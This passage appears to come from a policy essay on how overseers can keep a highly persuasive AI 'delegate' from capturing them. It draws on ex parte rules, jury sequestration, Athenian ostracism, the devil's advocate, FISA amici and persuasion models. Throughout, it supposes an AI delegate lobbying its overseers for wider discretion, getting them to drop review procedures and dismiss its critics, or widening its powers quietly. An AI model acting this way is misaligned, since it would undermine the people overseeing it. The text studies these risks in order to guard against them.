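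Many courts assume that judges do better. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this on 265 judges at five training conferences. Some judges read a short description of a case and ruled on it. Others read the same case with inadmissible information added, and either ruled it out themselves or were reminded that it didn't count. The table gives results for five kinds of information. The confession figures come from Bauer's summary in *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011).

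| Inadmissible information | What the judges decided | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
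| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted the defendant | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Confession taken in breach of the right to a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The averages overstate the effect of the settlement demands on a typical judge. The low demand reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high one raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. The effect of the old convictions was borderline statistically significant.

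The figures for the admission and the sexual history leave out judges who allowed the information, which could make the remaining judges different from those who never saw it, but this doesn't explain the gaps. Among all the judges who saw the information, 28% ruled for the plaintiff and 17% convicted the defendant. In both scenarios, judges who excluded the information decided much as those who allowed it did, although few judges allowed it.

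The judges did ignore the confession. They also ignored what the police found in a search when deciding whether the police had good enough reason to carry it out. Judges may have more practice with these rules, or care more about the rights behind them. But only about 100 judges saw the confession scenario, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. All the cases were also hypothetical and short, and a judge in a real trial would have much more evidence to weigh against one forbidden fact.

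These results cast doubt on part of the PATCO ruling. The D.C. Circuit presumed that officials can ignore matters outside the record, and accepted that a dinner had not affected the final vote. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges can tell which information they can ignore, and suggest that judges should perhaps withdraw from cases even when they feel no influence.

Earlier research suggests that people find it easier to disregard information when they do not need it to reach a sound decision, when it is not vivid or emotional, and when their minds are not busy with other tasks. It helps most if someone discredits the information. A relevant and accurate argument from a delegate to an overworked legislator would meet hardly any of these conditions.

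### Isolating a jury

*Sequestration* is the most complete form of exclusion. The court houses jurors in a hotel, and officers escort them to and from the trial. The jurors have no access to news or the internet, and officers monitor their calls and visits. This protects them from publicity, threats and the opinions of their friends.

Judges rarely sequester juries. They usually reserve sequestration for trials that attract intense publicity or put jurors in danger, and often limit it to deliberations. New York used to require it during deliberations in serious criminal cases but made it optional in 2001. In the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who murdered George Floyd, jurors went home every night until they began to deliberate.

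The main reason for this restraint is that sequestration separates jurors from their families and their work. The jury in O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995 spent almost nine months in isolation. Many of the jurors once refused to go to court after the judge reassigned three of their guards, and by the end he had dismissed ten jurors for various reasons. The remaining jurors acquitted Simpson after less than four hours of deliberation. Critics of sequestration fear that jurors hurry to get home, or come to resent whichever side seems to be prolonging the trial. But a quick verdict may just mean that the jurors found the case easy, and the evidence that isolation changes verdicts is mostly anecdotal.

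A jury can work in isolation because the lawyers on both sides bring everything it needs into the courtroom, but few overseers get everything they need that way.

### When the delegate is the main source of information

Legislators who refused all contact with an AI system that ran a benefits programme would have to rely on old audits and on whoever happened to write to them. The system probably could not persuade them, but they could not supervise it either. Even section 557(d), the strict rule for formal cases, avoids this outcome, because it gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

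Disclosure looks more promising, and in one respect it would work better with an AI system than with people. It took an FBI investigation and a two-week hearing to establish what Shanker said over dinner, whereas a computer can log every word of a conversation. But if each of 12 committee members talked to the system once every working day, they would have about 3,000 conversations a year. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded 37 factual claims per conversation, and at that rate critics would have about 111,000 claims a year to check.

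Disclosure also comes after the member has heard the argument. It lets an opponent reply but does not make the original message less persuasive. The judges in the experiments knew where their information had come from and that they should not use it, but it still affected many of their decisions.

Contact through other people is harder still to control. Section 557(d) forbids an interested person to "knowingly cause" someone else to make a private approach. This rule works when a lobbyist sends a colleague, but less well when a delegate has convinced a legislator's aides or constituents, who may repeat the argument sincerely without remembering where it came from. The South Coast air agency could not establish who was behind the emails it received about gas heaters, even though they left a written trail. It would also be difficult to show that an AI system had knowingly caused someone to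 make an approach.

The rules also assume that a decider can tell who is an outsider. If a committee's staff used another copy of the same AI model to summarise the evidence, it is unclear whether that would count as contact with the delegate. An AI system that worked inside the deciding agency but did not investigate or prosecute might fall outside both sections of the Act.

### Separation for a few decisions only

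These problems are much smaller if the separation covers only decisions about the delegate's own powers. Existing law is similarly limited. Section 554(d) keeps prosecutors out of the decision only in the cases they prosecute and factually related ones, and even there lets them testify. The D.C. Circuit likewise saw no reason for officials to stop discussing budgets because one was prosecuting a case before the other.

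An AI delegate could therefore keep reporting routine figures and answering questions about individual payments, but once somebody proposed to change its mandate, it would have to address the deciders in writing or at a public hearing, where others could respond. Overseers would still get its evidence, and since such decisions should be infrequent, they would lose little by going without its private advice. This form of the ex parte rules seems the most useful for preventing reverse capture.

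Its main weakness is timing. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (Sferra-Bonistalli, 2014) lists a case in which a court allowed private contacts because they took place before the agency published its proposal. A delegate could spend years persuading its overseers that its limits were too tight, then stop once they proposed loosening them. Starting the ban earlier would help, but the ban might have to be permanent for a delegate that always wanted more discretion, and that would bring back the problem of ignorance.

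Routine reports can also influence decisions about the delegate's mandate. A monthly figure for payments delayed by human approval is useful, but it also gives overseers a reason to remove human approval. Overseers could reduce this risk by choosing what the reports contain and by having one group of staff read them while another advises on the mandate. Legislatures with few staff would find this difficult.

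The ban would also fail if nobody noticed that a decision concerned the delegate's powers, as happened with Robert Moses's bond clause. An AI system's powers might grow in the same way, through a software update or a new reading of an old instruction, with no proceeding to trigger the ban.

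## Ancient defences against overly persuasive citizens

In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, almost every public decision followed a speech. Adult male citizens could attend the Assembly, address it and vote. Juries of several hundred untrained citizens decided lawsuits. A good speaker could gain great power without holding office, and the Athenians had several ways to limit him.

### The orator and the doctor

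Gorgias, a Sicilian teacher of rhetoric who came to Athens as an envoy in 427 BC, argues in *Encomium of Helen* that Helen doesn't deserve blame if a speech persuaded her to leave for Troy. He describes the power of speech with some pride, calling it "a powerful lord" that can stop fear and remove pain. He also compares speech to a drug. Just as some drugs end an illness and others end a life, some speeches give people courage and others poison their minds. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, argues that Gorgias could explain persuasion this way because he saw body and soul as a unity. Gorgias also called the *Encomium* a plaything, so it's hard to know how much of it he believed.

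In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after their own doctors had failed. He also says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of public physician, the orator would win. The skill that helps a doctor treat patients could therefore also give the doctor's job to someone without medical knowledge. Gorgias also promises that if you are persuasive, you will have the doctor "as your slave", in the translation published by Perseus.

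In Plato's dialogue, Socrates replies that the orator beats the doctor only before people who know nothing about medicine, and Gorgias agrees. If Socrates is right, overseers who know their subject should be fairly safe. But in the British experiments, the AI's lead was only slightly smaller among better-informed participants, though probably few of them were experts. The Athenians could not fill the Assembly with experts, so most of their defences, when they worked, did not require the audience to know more than the speaker.

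### How ostracism worked

Ostracism let the Athenians send a citizen away for ten years without proving that he had done anything wrong. They first used it in 487 BC, against a relative of their former tyrant. The University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens* and the ancient texts translated in CSUN's *An Athenian ostrakon of the fifth century B.C* describe the procedure:

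1. Around January each year, the Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism at all.
2. If a majority wanted one, the citizens set a day about two months later. Politicians used the time in between for propaganda.
3. On the day, officials fenced off part of the Agora, the main square, and left ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each voter scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, and handed it in face down.
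4. Officials counted the pieces. The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs and leave. He kept his property and the income from it.

Ostracism involved no charge and no defence speech. This seems unfair, and an ancient speech written as if for an ostracism complains about it. But it also stopped a brilliant speaker from talking his way out of exile on the day of the vote. Voters didn't have to find the flaw in his arguments, or even agree on what was wrong with him.

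Ancient writers disagree about what the 6,000-vote threshold for ostracism applied to. Plutarch, in *Plutarch's Lives* (1914 translation), says that the vote was void if fewer than 6,000 people took part. Philochorus, an earlier historian of Athens, seems to say that one man had to receive at least 6,000 votes. Under Plutarch's rule, if 6,000 people split their votes among five men, 1,201 votes could be enough to exile one of them. Under the other rule, at least a tenth of all citizens, and possibly a fifth, would have to agree on a name. Plutarch's version is probably right, according to the University of Giessen, and the Athenians used the same number as a minimum turnout for grants of citizenship. If Plutarch is right, a well-organised minority could remove a man whom most voters were content to keep.

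### Prepared potsherds and the last vote

Campaigners did organise. In 1937 the archaeologist Oscar Broneer was excavating on the north slope of the Acropolis, where a well held more than 190 pieces of pottery naming Themistocles, the general behind the naval victory over Persia at Salamis. The Agora Excavations' *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos* records one of the pieces Broneer found on the slope. Most of those in the well were the bases of drinking cups, according to Dickinson College Commentaries, and Broneer thought that only about fourteen people had written them all. Damen (2022), in *HIST 1100*, suggests that Themistocles' opponents prepared them for voters who could not easily write, then threw the leftovers down the well. Scribes may instead have made them to sell, with no interest in who lost.

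It's also unclear whether the campaign worked. Cartwright, in *Ostraka for Themistocles*, dates the pieces to 482 BC, about a decade before the Athenians ostracised Themistocles. In 482 they ostracised his rival Aristides instead.

Themistocles helped bring about the ostracism of Aristides. Plutarch reports that he spread a rumour that Aristides, by settling disputes privately, was replacing the courts and preparing to become a king. On the day of the vote, a man who couldn't write supposedly handed Aristides his potsherd, without recognising him, and asked him to write "Aristides" on it. The man had nothing against Aristides but was tired of hearing everyone call him "the Just". The story about the potsherd is probably too neat to be true. But the rumour points to a weakness in the procedure, which allowed no speeches on the day of the vote but left speakers two months to persuade people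 beforehand. A persuasive politician could use ostracism to get rid of the person most likely to oppose him. In the same way, an AI delegate might persuade its overseers to dismiss its most effective critic.

The last ostracism, in about 416 BC, removed the politician Hyperbolus. In Plutarch's account, the real contest was between Nicias and Alcibiades, the two most influential men in the city, who combined their supporters against Hyperbolus to save themselves. Plutarch says this disgusted the people so much that they gave up ostracism. This story may be a later invention. The historian Thucydides, who lived through these events, mentions no pact and says the Athenians expelled Hyperbolus because he was a scoundrel and a disgrace to the city. They never ostracised anyone again, although a century later the Assembly apparently still voted each year on whether to hold an ostracism.

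### Whether persuasiveness was the reason

Ancient authors mostly explain ostracism as a defence against tyranny. The Aristotelian *Constitution of the Athenians* says the law came from suspicion of powerful men, because the tyrant Pisistratus had started out as a popular leader and general. For three years the Athenians exiled friends of the tyrants, and after that anyone who seemed too powerful. One objection to this explanation is that exile was a very mild penalty for a would-be tyrant, whom the Athenians could have put to death. The University of Giessen adds that a fixed timetable and a limit of one exile a year made ostracism poorly suited to emergencies, and describes it as a political ritual that kept ambitious men nervous.

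In *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (2005), the historian Sara Forsdyke traces the mildness of ostracism to the violence that came before democracy, when leading families fought for power and drove each other out. Ostracism moved the decision to exile from those families to the people, who used it sparingly and on gentler terms. Her theory explains the mildness well, but it relies on the disputed view that the ostracism law dates from the founding of the democracy.

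Neither explanation is specifically about eloquence. Persuasiveness was part of being powerful in a city governed through speeches, but the voters who added remarks to their potsherds seldom complained about it. They accused Megacles, who was ostracised twice, of keeping expensive horses, and a man named Callias of siding with Persia.

The case of Pericles is hard to reconcile with the idea that ostracism was aimed at persuaders. His main rival was the politician Thucydides, not the historian of the same name. When asked which of them was the better wrestler, Thucydides said that whenever he threw Pericles, Pericles denied having fallen and convinced the people who had seen it. Yet the Athenians ostracised Thucydides rather than Pericles around 442 BC.

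### Aristotle on the man nobody can match

Aristotle discusses ostracism in the third book of his *Politics*, which the Internet Classics Archive publishes in translation. He argues that justice gives equal shares to equals. Someone who far exceeds everyone else in wealth, friends or political influence doesn't fit into a state built on equality, so there is "a kind of political justice" in removing him. Aristotle compares this to a chorus-master refusing to admit a singer who is louder or better than the rest of the choir. The comparison suits a very persuasive delegate, because the singer has done nothing wrong and may be the most talented person there. But Aristotle thinks a lawgiver should try to design a state that never needs this remedy, and he complains that cities had used it for factional ends.

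He then considers someone whose virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everybody else's. He says that people in the best state could not expel such a man for being good, but they could not rule him either, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. The only option left is for everyone to obey him gladly, as king for life. If this argument holds for an AI system, the overseers of a good enough delegate ought to stop overseeing it.

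The argument leaves out some options. A community could take the great man's advice but make the decisions itself, or give him an office under laws that others can change. Aristotle would object that this wrongs a superior person by treating him as an equal. That objection depends on the person having a claim to rule in proportion to his merit. It is far from obvious that an AI system would have such a claim.

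A harder problem is recognising such a man. In *A Treatise on Government* (another translation of the same work), Aristotle says that permanent rulers would be better if they surpassed the rest as clearly as gods and heroes do, "evident beyond a doubt", but that such rulers are not easy to find. Persuasion makes recognising them harder still, because a highly persuasive delegate could convince people of its supreme goodness whether or not it was real, and their glad obedience would look the same either way.

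Aristotle also sets out arguments on the other side. Doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, because they don't trust their judgment of their own case. A lawful king needs guards, but they should be weaker than the people as a whole. A crowd can judge better than one excellent man, just as a feast many people contribute to is better than a dinner one man provides. Aristotle applies these arguments mainly to states whose citizens are roughly equal, and still makes an exception for the man of supreme virtue. But the point about doctors seems to hold even without that equality, because being more able than everyone else doesn't make someone impartial about how much power he should have.

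Vander Waerdt, in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, takes the exception to cover only the best regime, where every citizen is fully good. On his reading, any other regime may justly ostracise a man of incomparable virtue to preserve itself. Since no actual state has met that standard, Aristotle's argument would let any real body of overseers dismiss even a perfect delegate.

### Clocks and the rule against digression

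Athenian courts also limited how long speakers could talk. In private lawsuits, each side was given the same amount of water, which drained from a clay pot through a spout at the bottom, and had to stop speaking when it ran out. An attendant blocked the spout while the clerk read out laws and witness statements. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the largest private claims allowed ten measures of water for each main speech. A surviving pot holds two measures and empties in about six minutes, so a main speech could last roughly half an hour.

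The clock let both sides say about the same amount, so it didn't depend on jurors seeing through a speaker. Equalising output also removed the AI's lead over elite debaters when researchers held it to human speed and length. But the clock didn't limit skill. A rich litigant could pay a professional such as Lysias or Demosthenes to write his half-hour speech, and nothing stopped him from talking to people outside the court. The Assembly, which made the most important decisions, doesn't seem to have used clocks in this way.

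The Areopagus, an old court that tried murder and deliberate wounding, had a stricter rule against straying from the matter at issue. Aristotle approved of it in his *Rhetoric* because he thought stirring up pity or anger in a judge was like warping a ruler before using it. The rule relied on judges to notice digressions, but digressions are easier to notice than falsehoods.

Good speakers could still get round the rule against irrelevant matter. In a speech Lysias wrote for a man accused of wounding a rival called Simon, the defendant says he would like to describe Simon's bad character at length. He tells only one story, in which Simon turned up late for a battle, beat his commanding officer and was expelled from the army, and then says he will stop because the court doesn't allow irrelevant matter. The rule would probably do even less to restrain an AI delegate that kept to the subject.

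### Making speakers answer for their advice

Anyone who proposed a decree in the Assembly was personally responsible for it. Any citizen could prosecute the proposer for breaking existing law, in a case called a *graphe paranomon*. The prosecution suspended the decree until a jury heard the case. If the jury convicted within a year of the proposal, the decree became void and the proposer usually paid a fine. After three convictions he lost the right to make proposals. To discourage frivolous cases, a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes also paid a fine.

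The procedure gave a second audience the chance to catch faults the first had missed. The jurors were over thirty, had sworn an oath and heard from an opponent with a strong reason to find them. They still had to see through the speaker, who could be just as persuasive in court as he had been in the Assembly.

The Athenians could also prosecute someone for deceiving the people. In 489 BC the general Miltiades, famous for his victory at Marathon, asked them for seventy ships, an army and money. He would not say which country he meant to attack, only that he would make them rich. They agreed, but his attack on the island of Paros failed, and they tried him for deceiving them and fined him fifty talents, an enormous sum. This defence did not require anyone to see through the speaker when the decision was made, because people could judge him later by the result. But by then the harm was done,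 and a jury can easily mistake bad luck for deceit.

Both procedures failed when the Assembly wanted to override them. In 406 BC Athens won a sea battle, but its generals left shipwrecked sailors to drown and blamed a storm. The politician Callixenus proposed trying all the generals with a single vote. Xenophon, a contemporary historian, reports that some citizens tried to prosecute Callixenus for making an unlawful proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people doing what they wanted, and the objectors withdrew after someone threatened to include them in the same vote. The Athenians executed six generals. They soon regretted it and ordered charges against Callixenus and others for deceiving them, but the accused escaped before the trial.

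Five years earlier, men planning to replace the democracy with an oligarchy had dealt with the problem more directly. They first got a meeting of the Assembly to let anyone make any proposal without risk of prosecution, and then proposed the new constitution. An AI delegate might likewise find it easier to persuade overseers to drop a tiresome review procedure than to win a large new power while the procedure is still in force.

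A fine would have little effect on an AI system, but automatic suspension could still work well. If any member of a legislature could suspend an extension of the delegate's powers until a separate body had examined it, the delegate would have to persuade both bodies, and its opponents would have time to prepare.

### A second vote on Mytilene

In 427 BC the Athenian Assembly did roughly what Aristotle later thought unlikely: a large number of people all lost their tempers and went wrong at the same moment. Mytilene, an allied city on the island of Lesbos, had revolted and then surrendered. The Athenians voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children, and they sent a ship with the order.

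By the next day many had second thoughts, and envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian supporters got the officials to reopen the question. The historian Thucydides gives two of the speeches. Cleon, whom he calls the most persuasive man in Athens then, defended the massacre and scolded the citizens for treating debates as entertainment and falling for clever speakers. Diodotus argued that killing everyone would only make future rebels fight to the end. He also said Athenians had become so suspicious of speakers that even someone with good advice had to lie to be believed.

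Diodotus narrowly won. A second ship set out about a day behind the first, with a crew that ate at the oars and slept in turns, and it arrived just in time to stop the massacre. The Athenians still executed the men they held most responsible, about a thousand if the figure in the manuscripts is right.

The delay helped without anyone having to expose Cleon. People calmed down, and those who disagreed with him had another chance to speak. But the delay was improvised and depended on officials willing to reopen a settled matter, and it worked because the order hadn't yet reached Lesbos. One night may also be too short a delay against AI persuasion, since the experiments that found its effects fading didn't measure them again until at least a month later.

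A second debate can also make things worse. In 415 BC the Athenians voted to send sixty ships to Sicily. A few days later Nicias tried to change their minds, first by arguing against the expedition and then by exaggerating how large a force it would need. They gave him the larger force, and almost all of it was lost. A delegate whose first request failed would welcome a rule that made it easy to vote again. Requiring a delay before any extension takes effect, without a matching right to reopen a refusal, would keep more of what worked in the Mytilene case.

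### Rome sends a philosopher home

In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to ask the Senate to reduce a fine. One of them, Carneades, was a sceptic who could argue either side of almost any question. Later sources say that he gave a public speech praising justice and refuted it in another the next day, although some scholars doubt this. Young Romans flocked to hear him.

Carneades alarmed Cato the Elder, who complained, according to Pliny the Elder, that it was hard to tell what the truth was when Carneades argued. In Plutarch's account, Cato tried to have the philosophers sent home rather than refute Carneades. He urged the Senate to decide the embassy's business quickly, so that they could go back to teaching Greeks and young Romans could again listen to their own laws and magistrates.

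Cato only had to recognise that he and his colleagues couldn't judge Carneades' arguments, which is much easier for an outmatched overseer than finding the errors in them. But such a rule shuts out good arguments along with bad ones, and Carneades' case about the fine may have been a good one. The rule also came too late to stop the embassy from succeeding, since the Senate cut the fine from 500 talents to 100. It didn't keep Greek philosophy out for long either, and within a few generations ambitious Romans such as Cicero were going to Athens to study it.

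The Senate could easily send Carneades away because Rome didn't depend on him for anything, but Athens sometimes needed the men it had ostracised. By the time Persia invaded in 480 BC, the Athenians had recalled their exiles, including Aristides. A few decades later they brought back the general Cimon early, according to some ancient accounts because they needed him to make peace with Sparta. Legislators who suspended an AI system that ran their benefits programme would face the same pressure to reinstate it as soon as payments stopped, unless they had kept people or other systems able to do the work.

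## Institutions that appoint someone to argue the other side

Cato sent a persuasive speaker away. An overseer who depends on her delegate can't do that, but she can appoint a *rival advocate*, a person or system whose job is to argue against the dominant persuader before the same decision-maker. The Catholic Church used one for almost four centuries when it chose its saints, and most American states use one when they set electricity prices. Rival advocates seem to help most when they have access to the evidence, staff to study it and the right to appeal.

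### What theory expects from an opponent

A sceptical overseer treats a delegate's silence as bad news, but many overseers are not so sceptical. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties could make up for this lack of scepticism. The parties in their model provide information that the decider can verify.

Suppose the delegate has a safety grade from 1 to 5, and its overseer naively assumes that silence means an average grade of 3. If the grade is 1 or 2, the delegate keeps quiet and the overseer overrates it. Now suppose an opponent has the same audit report and wants the delegate to have as little freedom as possible. The delegate publishes a 4 or a 5, and the opponent publishes a 1 or a 2. If both keep quiet, the grade is 3, as the overseer assumed, so she gets the right answer every time without being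 suspicious or clever.

This works because the two sides want opposite things and both have the report. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally protect an unsophisticated decider when the two sides' interests are less opposed. She also needs representative evidence. If 100 of a delegate's 10,000 case files contain a serious error, the delegate can show her 50 perfect files and the opponent can show her 50 of the flawed ones. If she simply counted, she would think that half of all the files were flawed, when the true share is 1%.

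*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies several persuaders who each choose what information to produce. Suppose an overseer knows that only 30 of 100 requests are safe. A delegate with a lenient test can still get 60 approved. Now suppose an opponent who always wants a refusal can run another test on those 60, half of which are safe. If that test proves one request safe, only 29 of the other 59 are safe, and the overseer refuses all 59. The delegate can then get 58 of those approved with another lenient test, which the opponent can answer in the same way. One side always gains from a further test until the overseer knows exactly which requests are safe, so she ends up approving only those 30.

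Adding persuaders can increase or reduce what the decider learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each must be able to add any further information to what the others provide, without anyone's help. An opponent without access to the delegate's system or its cases can't run its own tests, so this guarantee would not apply. *Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing persuaders together revealed more than one did alone.

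Evidence usually takes work to find. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two partisans to find it may cost less than hiring one neutral investigator. Suppose an overseer can widen a mandate, narrow it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to widen it takes 12 units of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, as does a search for reasons to narrow it. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the mandate stays as it is. The overseer can't see how hard anyone worked, so she pays according to the decision.

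Suppose a neutral investigator earns a fee only if the mandate changes. Searching for reasons on one side gives him a 40% chance of that, and searching on both sides raises it only to 48%, because the reasons he finds may cancel out. Each search takes 12 units of effort, so the fee must be 150 to make the second search worthwhile for an extra 8 percentage points. The overseer then pays 72 on average for 24 units of effort. If she instead hires an advocate for each side and pays each only when his own side wins, each has a 24% chance of winning. A fee of 50 is then enough to make each advocate search, and she pays 24 on average for both. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no fee would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

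Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that this result requires the overseer to commit to paying by outcome. In their own model, experts care directly about what the decider believes, and each puts less effort into finding evidence when another expert is also looking. As a result, the decider can be better off with one biased expert than with two who disagree.

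### When one side is far abler

The two advocates in the example were equally good at finding evidence. If the opponent's search succeeded 10% of the time and the delegate's still succeeded 40% of the time, the delegate's side would win in 36% of cases and the opponent's in 6%, even if good reasons existed equally often on both sides. The overseer could correct for this by giving less weight to the opponent's failure to find anything, but she would need to know how much better the delegate was at finding evidence.

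The gap in ability between the delegate and its opponent matters less when a single document, such as an audit report, settles the question, because anyone can hand it over. The gap still matters if the opponent has to find that document among a million pages. The delegate may also disclose less when its opponent is weak. In *Competition in Information Disclosure*, a model of persuaders promoting rival proposals, persuaders disclose more when they face a stronger opponent.

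In these models, evidence is also equally convincing whoever presents it. If an overseer is swayed by the number of claims, as participants in the British experiments seem to have been, a slow opponent could lose despite having the better evidence.

### The Church's official opponent

Pope Sixtus V established the office of Promoter of the Faith in 1587. People called its holder the devil's advocate because he had to raise every reasonable objection to making someone a saint. He questioned the evidence for the candidate's virtues and miracles, and the candidate's supporters had to answer him. Important steps in the process were valid only if he was present. Prospero Lambertini, who later became Pope Benedict XIV, held the office for about twenty years.

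In 1983 Pope John Paul II largely ended this contest. The Promoter kept his title but now chaired a meeting of theologians, and an official called a relator supervised the preparation of each case. John Paul canonised 482 people in his 26-year reign, nearly all of them after the reform. His predecessors canonised 98 between 1900 and 1978.

The same reform also cut the number of miracles that a case usually needed and shortened the wait after a candidate's death, and John Paul wanted saints from more parts of the world, so the missing opponent may not explain the whole increase. Three groups of martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China account for 340 of his 482 saints. The Church had beatified almost all of these martyrs under the old procedure, and beatification is the last step before sainthood. Even without the three groups, he canonized 142 saints, more than his predecessors' total over a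 period three times as long, so the process had clearly become easier. We can't tell from the counts how much of that came from weakening the devil's advocate, or whether the Church made more mistakes without him.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers on group decisions have tested the same role in experiments, and in 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined their results in a meta-analysis. People who received an expert's recommendation and a devil's advocate's critique of it made better decisions on average than people who received only the recommendation. Presenting a whole counter-plan built on opposite assumptions had no such clear advantage over the expert's recommendation alone.

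An overseer who hears only from her delegate is much like the participants who received only the expert's recommendation. The result suggests that even an assigned critic is better than none, although the participants were mostly students working on set problems.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter thought of more and better solutions than groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent worked better than all three versions of the assigned role they tested. In related work, they found that an assigned critic could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

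These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic. But they suggest that overseers might listen politely to an official opponent, feel that they had considered both sides, and approve the request with more confidence than before. One remedy is to recruit people who already doubt the delegate and let them choose their own objections.

### A court that heard only the government

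Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The court has 11 judges and normally hears only from the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*. Its proceedings are secret because a suspect who could contest a request would know about the surveillance.

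In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the bulk collection of Americans' phone records by the National Security Agency (NSA). The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The law allowed the court to order a company to hand over records if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that all the records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The judge accepted this reading without writing an opinion to explain it. By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times.

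The court also depended on the government for its facts. It had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that analysts reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been comparing new records every day with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The government's earlier reports to the court had misdescribed the list. The judge, Reggie Walton, found that the agency had broken the rules so often that they had never worked effectively, but he let the programme continue under tighter control.

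The phone companies had the right to challenge the orders, but none did while the programme was secret. The law protected them from lawsuits if they complied, so they had little to gain by objecting. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the Guardian published an order leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The court issued its first full written defence of the programme that August.

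Civil liberties lawyers then challenged the programme in ordinary courts. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York heard both sides and accepted the government's reading of the law. In May 2015 a federal appeals court unanimously rejected that reading, holding that the government had read "relevant" too broadly. An opponent in 2006 might therefore have changed the outcome, though the New York ruling suggests this was not certain.

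### The advocates Congress added

In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and gave the court a panel of outside advisers called *amici curiae* (friends of the court). Under the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, as amended in 2024, the presiding judges must designate at least five people for the panel. The court must appoint at least one of them when it thinks a request involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that inappropriate. An amicus may argue for Americans' privacy, but only on issues the court identifies. The court also decides which documents are relevant to the amicus's work, and the government does not have to hand over privileged information.

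Appeals are just as unequal. The government can ask a higher court to review a refused request, but an amicus has no right to appeal a granted one. After granting a request, the court itself decides whether to refer a legal question to the higher court.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports that the court received 352 applications in 2024, not counting requests to approve whole programmes. It refused none outright, but it modified 69 and partly denied 15, together almost a quarter of the total. That year the court and its appeal court made seven amicus appointments, involving five people. Each person appointed to a case counts separately, so amici took part in at most seven cases.

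The number is low partly by design, because most applications raise no new legal question. But errors of fact can matter as much as errors of law. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The applications depended on facts about Page, so the rule on new interpretations did not require an amicus.

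The Act now requires a separate check when the government asks to conduct electronic surveillance of an American. A lawyer designated by the presiding judge must review the application and give the court a written analysis of its weaknesses. The lawyer may recommend approval, so the role is closer to an auditor's than an opponent's. The Act gives the lawyer no power to investigate independently.

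The 2024 amendments also required the court to consider appointing amici for its yearly review of Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications from American companies without individual court orders. In July 2024 the court appointed amici within four days of receiving the government's revised procedures, according to ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in testimony to Congress that the amendments had weakened the amici overall by restricting the issues they could address and favouring former government staff. She said the court still heard only from the government in too many cases. One Senate amendment (Congressional Record, 2024) would have widened the court's duty to appoint amici, but Congress did not include it in the law.

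Section 702 and the rest of its part of the Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes. Collection continues under a one-year approval that the court gave in March 2026. The amicus rules are in a different part of the Act and appear to remain in force. In mid-November Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

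Civil liberties groups want the amici to have better access to information, but a coalition letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) still called the amici a valuable improvement. Their influence is hard to measure because much of the court's work remains secret and nobody can compare the same case with and without them.

A similar rule for an AI delegate would share a weakness with the ban on private contact, because an opponent would appear only if the overseer noticed that a request was new or significant.

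### Consumer advocates and electricity prices

The best statistical evidence comes from American electricity regulation. A state commission decides what profit a power company may earn, using cost figures and forecasts that come largely from the company. As prices rose in the 1970s, people worried that companies had captured their regulators, and many states responded by creating a public office to argue for consumers. By 2003, 33 states had passed laws creating such an office.

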